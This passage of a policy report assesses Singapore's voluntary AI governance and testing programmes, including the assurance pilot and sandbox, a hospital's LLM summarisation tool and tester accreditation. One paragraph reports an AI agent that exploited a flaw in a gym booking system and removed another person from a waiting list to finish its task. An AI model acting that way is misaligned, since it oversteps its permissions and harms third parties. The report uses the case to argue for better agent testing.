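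None of the official documents discussed here names a company that changed a particular system because of the framework. Changi General Hospital's external test fits one of the framework's recommendations, but it is better evidence of uptake of the assurance pilot than of the framework.

IMDA has moved faster with its framework for agentic AI, updating it in May 2026, four months after the launch. The update added case studies and good practices from over 50 organisations, according to IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026). JD Supra's law tracker, *AI Watch*, describes the framework's purpose as giving organisations an overview of the risks of agents and emerging ways to manage them.

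Case studies are more informative than a list of names because they show what a company did. However, IMDA's figure of 50 includes both case studies and advice on good practice, so it is not a count of companies following the framework. Four months is also a short time to read new guidance, redesign an AI agent and write up the results, so many contributors were probably describing things they already did. Their contributions can improve the guidance, but uptake would mean companies changing what they do because of it.

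### How many companies could use the framework?

The potential audience has grown quickly, according to IMDA's figures. The 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026) and the earlier ones from IMDA's 2024/2025 annual report.

| Year | Small and medium-sized companies using AI | Larger companies using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.2% | 44.0% |
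| 2024 | 14.5% | 62.5% |
| 2025 | 23.4% | 70.4% |

The share of smaller companies using AI rose more than fivefold in two years, according to IMDA. Its figures cover AI in general and do not show how many companies offer generative AI applications to others. Not all companies that use AI need the framework. A company whose staff use a purchased chatbot is mostly an end user, with few responsibilities under the framework beyond following the terms of use.

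Companies that do need the framework may struggle to apply it. In an opinion article, *Adoption is not capability*, Sopri (2026) argued that many Singapore firms depend on one person for all their AI capability. If so, that person could have to handle the 106 AI Verify checks as well as keep the system running.

IMDA could learn more about uptake through its surveys of companies that use AI. According to its annual report, more than half of these companies planned to improve their data infrastructure, redesign processes and adopt new AI tools, and almost seven in ten intended to train their staff. These answers concern investment and skills, but IMDA could also ask which governance guidance companies follow and what they changed as a result.

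### Does voluntary guidance work?

The main argument for voluntary guidance is speed. IMDA revised the agentic framework within four months, and six large organisations were publicly linked to the chatbot guidelines in the week of their launch. Companies may also be more open about their problems when they are helping to write advice rather than rules. IMDA says that deployers know their own applications best, and that universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so much.

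The main argument against a voluntary framework is that nobody knows who complies. For example, Singapore's 2024 framework encourages companies to set up processes for reporting incidents but does not oblige them to use them. If few incidents come to light, AI systems could be working well, or companies could be having incidents and not reporting them. The framework describes the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. A legal duty would not solve the problem completely, since companies can break the law, but a regulator would at least know who had filed a report.

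There is convincing evidence that IMDA can write guidance and find supporters quickly, but much less on whether companies behave differently. Voluntary guidance could still be the better choice for such a fast-changing technology, especially if IMDA checked the results.

The chatbot info card would be an easy place to start measuring uptake. IMDA says it will monitor how deployers implement the cards, and the 12-month period that the six organisations mentioned ends in July 2027. Anyone will then be able to check whether their public chatbots have a card.

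## Whether the promised pilots and programmes were delivered

For most of Singapore's pilots and testing programmes, unlike the chatbot info cards, it is already possible to compare the promise with the result.

| Promise | Due | Delivered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: implementation guidelines for the generative AI framework | No date | In parts, from May 2025 | Testing checks, a starter kit and chatbot guidelines |
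| May 2024: testing tools for MLCommons' safety benchmark | Autumn 2024, for the benchmark | Chinese version on show in May 2025 | AILuminate benchmark |
| February 2025: Global AI Assurance Pilot | May 2025 | 29 May 2025 | Main report and 17 case studies |
| May 2025: a successor to the pilot | No date | 7 July 2025 | Global AI Assurance Sandbox |
| May 2025: final starter kit for testing LLM applications | No date | January 2026 | Version 1.0 |
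| May 2025: AI for Good pilots abroad with the UN Development Programme | No date | Unclear | None reported |
| January 2026: guidelines for testing AI agents | No date | 14 October 2026 | Second starter kit |
| May 2026: accreditation of testing firms | Third quarter of 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Five accredited firms |

Five of the eight promises clearly led to what officials had described, but only three came with a date. The assurance pilot had the tightest deadline, and most of the later programmes developed from it.

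### How the assurance pilot worked

IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) said the pilot would shape future testing standards, help grow the market for outside testers, and inform governance frameworks. The AI Verify Foundation's primer, *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), promised a report and a showcase at ATxSG that May. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025) records that the organisers met this deadline, releasing the findings and case studies on 29 May.

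The AI Verify Foundation matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. The introduction to its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the rules. Each application had to use at least one LLM or similar model and be live or on its way to going live, which ruled out experiments. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model.

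For example, testing only the model would miss the error if a bank's chatbot retrieved the wrong policy document and gave a customer the wrong answer.

Each pair then had to decide which risks mattered, find or write suitable test data, run the application on it, and judge the results. The executive summary of *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes what they chose:

- **Applications:** Twelve served internal users and five served external ones. Twelve had a person reviewing or supervising the AI's work. They came from 10 industries.
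- **Risks:** Deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and unsafe content.
- **Test data:** Most pairs used data made for the particular application. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check outward-facing applications for unsafe content.
- **Scoring:** People reviewed the outputs, or a second LLM acted as a judge. Many participants warned that LLM judges make mistakes and need checking against human scores.

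The finding on benchmarks is a problem for Moonshot's ready-made tests, because a company that writes its own tests has to do the part of testing that the pilot's participants found hard.

The organisers recommended that companies test for the risks that matter in their own setting, expect to create their own test data, check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and be cautious about using LLMs to score answers. According to The Straits Times, they also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results.

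### Changi General Hospital's colonoscopy tool

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital's tool extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, from doctors' free-text reports on colonoscopies and on the tissue samples taken during them. It also recommends follow-up care based on guidelines from a US medical task force. The tool uses a fine-tuned version of the LLM Claude, which the hospital accesses through a government platform called PAIR.

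The hospital wanted to use the tool widely without a person checking every summary. It already scored summaries automatically, using a method based on a popular open-source metric, but wasn't sure the scores matched expert judgement.

SoftServe, a digital consulting company, tested the facts and the recommendations separately. Hospital staff and medical experts prepared correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports. The hospital adjusted its prompt so the tool would list the eight facts in a fixed format, and SoftServe turned the medical guidelines into rules written in Python. Ordinary code could then score the results without an LLM judge.

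| Test | What it checked | Published findings |
|---|---|---|
| A | Do the extracted facts match the experts' answers? | Some errors, but no error rate |
| B | Does the recommendation match the experts' answer? | Sometimes correct even when a fact was wrong |
| C | Are the extracted facts consistent with each other? | None |
| D | Does the recommendation follow from the guidelines? | None |
| E | Are the experts' own answers consistent? | Not run |

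The result for test B is the most useful. Different facts can lead to the same recommendation, so the tool could misread a report and still give the right advice. For example, a patient with one large polyp might need the same follow-up whether the tool counted two polyps in total or three. A hospital that checked only the advice would miss the error, and a similar error could change the advice for the next patient.

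The tests also had problems. The Python rules left out some unusual cases, and the reasons for some recommendations were unclear when compared with the guidelines. The case study reports that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But it also reports that the one-at-a-time method produced the reference answers that test A treated as correct, so it is unclear how anyone measured its accuracy.

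The scores are confidential, but even perfect scores would have left a good deal of doubt, because 100 reports is a small sample. If the tool had made no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen reports, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. That limit would fall to about 0.3% with 1,000 reports, the number the case study suggests for further validation.

The pilot also did not test the tool on synthetic reports, which could have covered more abbreviations and unusual histories. The case study did not include the promised comparison between SoftServe's method and the hospital's original metric.

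The two teams spent about 30 hours on the work, and running the LLM cost very little. That is not much time or money for a test of a clinical tool, although the hospital would need more expert time to check each later change.

SoftServe and the hospital proposed sending uncertain cases to a person and showing the source sentence for each extracted fact, so that a doctor could check it quickly. They also concluded that an expert had to stay involved after the tool went into use. This was a setback for the hospital, which had hoped to avoid manual checks, but it was arguably the most valuable thing the hospital learned. The case study does not report whether the hospital adopted the proposals or changed its plans for the tool.

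### From pilot to sandbox

In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the pilot's organisers suggested continuing the work, perhaps as an "assurance clinic". The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, dates the launch to 7 July 2025.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). This total almost certainly includes the pilot's 17 applications. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts the 30 from February 2025, when the pilot began, and subtracting the 17 leaves 13, the number of new pairings the foundation presented in May 2026.

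The pilot handled 17 applications in about three months, and the sandbox added 13 in about ten. The sandbox may have been slower because companies join it when they are ready, whereas the pilot had a fixed deadline. Companies are also asked to bring applications that add something new, such as an industry or type of risk that the pilot did not cover. This makes the cases more informative for other companies, but unrepresentative of Singapore's AI applications as a whole.

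The new cases include some sensitive uses. AIDX tested a chatbot that gives children and young people emotional support, and Asenion tested an AI agent for recruitment. Changi General Hospital took part again with a different tester, Guardrails AI, and a different tool, a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about treatment and medication doses. Its return suggests that it found the first test worthwhile.

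These programmes provide much better evidence of use than Moonshot's download figures. The foundation names the deployer, the tester and the type of application for nearly all of the 13 new cases, although it does not name the company behind a retail chatbot that Vulcan tested.

### Who chose the testers, and who saw the results?

The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers, but the deployer chooses its partner after "commercial discussions", according to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. The pair then has three months to finish the tests and write a case study.

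IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for introductions or advice. The tester may charge the deployer, particularly if the tester has already done a free test in the pilot or sandbox. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation's guide for participants, said the organisers were "working towards partial funding" for deployers. The foundation still used this wording in its FAQ after announcing the accreditation programme in May 2026, so deployers may still have been waiting for the money.

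This arrangement gives testers a reason to keep deployers happy, because a tester may hope for more work from the company whose chatbot it is criticising. Financial auditors have the same problem, but outsiders get less information from the sandbox than they would from audited accounts.

The test results stay between the deployer and the tester unless either asks to share them. Participants publish "limited details (not actual test results)", such as the application's design, the testing method and the difficulties they faced. A deployer can also exclude regulators from its test.

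So failure rates are deliberately not published. Confidentiality probably helps with recruitment, since few hospitals would volunteer for a test that might make their error rate public. But a case study can look much the same whether the application did well or badly, so readers can learn how to test a similar tool but not whether this one is safe to use.

Neither the executive summary of the pilot report nor the hospital's case study mentions a deployer fixing, delaying or withdrawing a product because of a test. Some may well have done so privately. The foundation could find out, without naming anyone, by asking all 30 how many faults their testers found and how many they fixed.

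### The two starter kits

IMDA also drew on the pilot for its starter kit, a set of voluntary instructions for companies that want to test their own LLM applications. It published a draft in May 2025 and took comments until 25 June. The final version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), reports that more than 60 companies responded.

The draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and hostile prompts. The AI Verify Foundation now lists a fifth, bias in decision-making. The kit explains how companies can identify the relevant risks, test for them, and decide whether the results are good enough. Moonshot now includes the kit's core benchmarks. It also follows the kit's advice to report the statistical uncertainty in each score and to study individual failures. Both practices would have been useful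 with the hospital's 100 reports.

AI agents need a different kind of test, because an agent can complete its task in an unacceptable way. Chee gives the example of an agent in Australia that, while trying to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent had completed its task could have given it full marks.

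Computer Weekly reported that IMDA was already working on guidelines for testing agents when it launched its agentic AI framework in January 2026. The resulting kit came out on 14 October. According to AsiaOne, its four steps are identifying the risks, designing tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. The logs show which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, and whether it stayed within its permissions.

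IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the agent kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The kit is less than two months old, so a lack of published results from users means very little so far.

Singapore is also trying to turn this work into an international standard. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on methods for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) traces the proposal to the starter kit, the sandbox and the AI Verify toolkit. The proposal partly fulfils the pilot's aim of shaping standards, though other countries still have to agree to it.

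### Was tester accreditation late?

Testing firms had asked for an accreditation scheme during the pilot. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro argued that it could make testing more consistent, and others wanted to give customers more confidence. The foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme assesses firms on five points:

- technical skill in the specific tests they offer, judged against guidelines such as the first starter kit
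- track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore
- financial sustainability
- capacity to carry out the work
- whether the services they advertise match what they can do

Accreditation is free for firms and lasts 12 months. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that it covers particular skills and does not mean a firm can test every kind of AI system. Neither Chee nor AsiaOne reports which skills the foundation recognised in each firm, information a customer would need before hiring one.

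Accreditation applies to the testing firm and does not certify the products it tests. The AI Verify Foundation warns that an assessment covers only the agreed risks at the time of the test. If a company later changes its chatbot, the result may no longer apply. The scheme also excludes continuous monitoring, audits of how a company governs its AI, and risks from connecting the AI to other companies' systems.

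The programme officially launched two weeks after its reported deadline. EDB (2026) carried a report that the scheme would launch "by the third quarter of 2026", which ended on 30 September. The AI Verify Foundation says that it officially launched the programme and announced the first accredited firms on the same day. Chee and AsiaOne date that announcement to 14 October.

But Md Nur reported in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that applications would open in the third quarter. They may well have opened then, since the foundation had to assess five firms before it could name them. If they did open late, the delay was trivial.

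The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had shown early interest, as had three firms that are not on the list: Asenion, which the foundation had named, and Advai and Ernst & Young, which Md Nur had named. The three have not necessarily failed an assessment. They may have decided not to apply, or the foundation may still be considering their applications.

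Four of the five firms in the first accredited group had already carried out nine of the 13 latest sandbox tests, so the foundation had experience it could examine. It is less clear whether two firms would reach the same result on the same system, as participants in the pilot wanted, because each of the 13 applications had only one tester. The foundation could check this by giving two accredited firms the same chatbot and comparing their findings.

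### Other promises from ATxSG

When IMDA and the foundation released the generative AI framework in May 2024, the foundation said it would develop implementation guidelines with its members. The extended AI Verify checks, the first starter kit and the chatbot guidelines appear to fulfil part of this promise. They cover testing and disclosure fairly well, but offer less guidance on matters such as how a company should share legal responsibility with its suppliers.

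The foundation's work with MLCommons also continued. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems* reports that on 30 May 2025 the foundation presented a Chinese version of the AILuminate safety benchmark, which it had developed with MLCommons and the National University of Singapore. This does not show whether the original benchmark met its autumn 2024 date.

A promise from ATxSG 2025 is the hardest to trace. The Straits Times reported that AI Singapore, a national programme, would sign an agreement with the UN Development Programme and "explore" AI for Good pilots in Southeast Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific Islands. IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025), published less than two weeks after the event, does not mention this. Pilots may have followed without much publicity, but AI Singapore could also have kept a promise to explore them without running any.

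### Outside assessments

Almost everything known about these programmes comes from the people who run or take part in them. Singapore's national contact point submitted the sandbox's entry to the OECD database, and an OECD analyst later updated it. The entry describes the sandbox's aims but does not evaluate its results.

Resaro and the non-profit Partnership on AI published a report that draws on work connected with the pilot, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. The report promotes a method that scores AI systems on a five-level scale instead of passing or failing them. The report is not an independent assessment of whether the programme worked, because Resaro took part in the pilot and sells testing.

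An independent evaluator would first need deployers and testers to share their confidential results.
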